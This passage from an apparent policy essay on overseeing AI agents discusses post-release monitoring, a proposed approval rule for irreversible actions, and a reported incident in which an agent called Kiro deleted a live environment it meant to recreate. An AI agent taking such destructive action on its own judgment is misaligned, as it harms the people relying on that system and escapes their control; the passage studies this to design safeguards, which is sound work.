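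Anthropic also argues that tests before release cannot fully show how autonomously an agent will work, because users and products affect this too. It therefore recommends monitoring agents after release. This is a good reason to add checks, but it would be a poor reason to weaken the tests that only a developer can run.

A narrower rule that required approval only for irreversible actions might keep most of the benefit with far fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that figure is about right, the rule would interrupt an agent about eight times in every thousand actions. The true number may differ, because Claude classified the actions and had incomplete information about what happened afterwards.

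Such a rule should not leave the agent to decide which actions are irreversible. Kiro reportedly meant to recreate the environment it deleted, so it might well have classed the deletion as reversible. It would be safer to have ordinary software block deletions in a live system until a second person approves them. An inspector could test that block before the agent starts work by trying to delete something.
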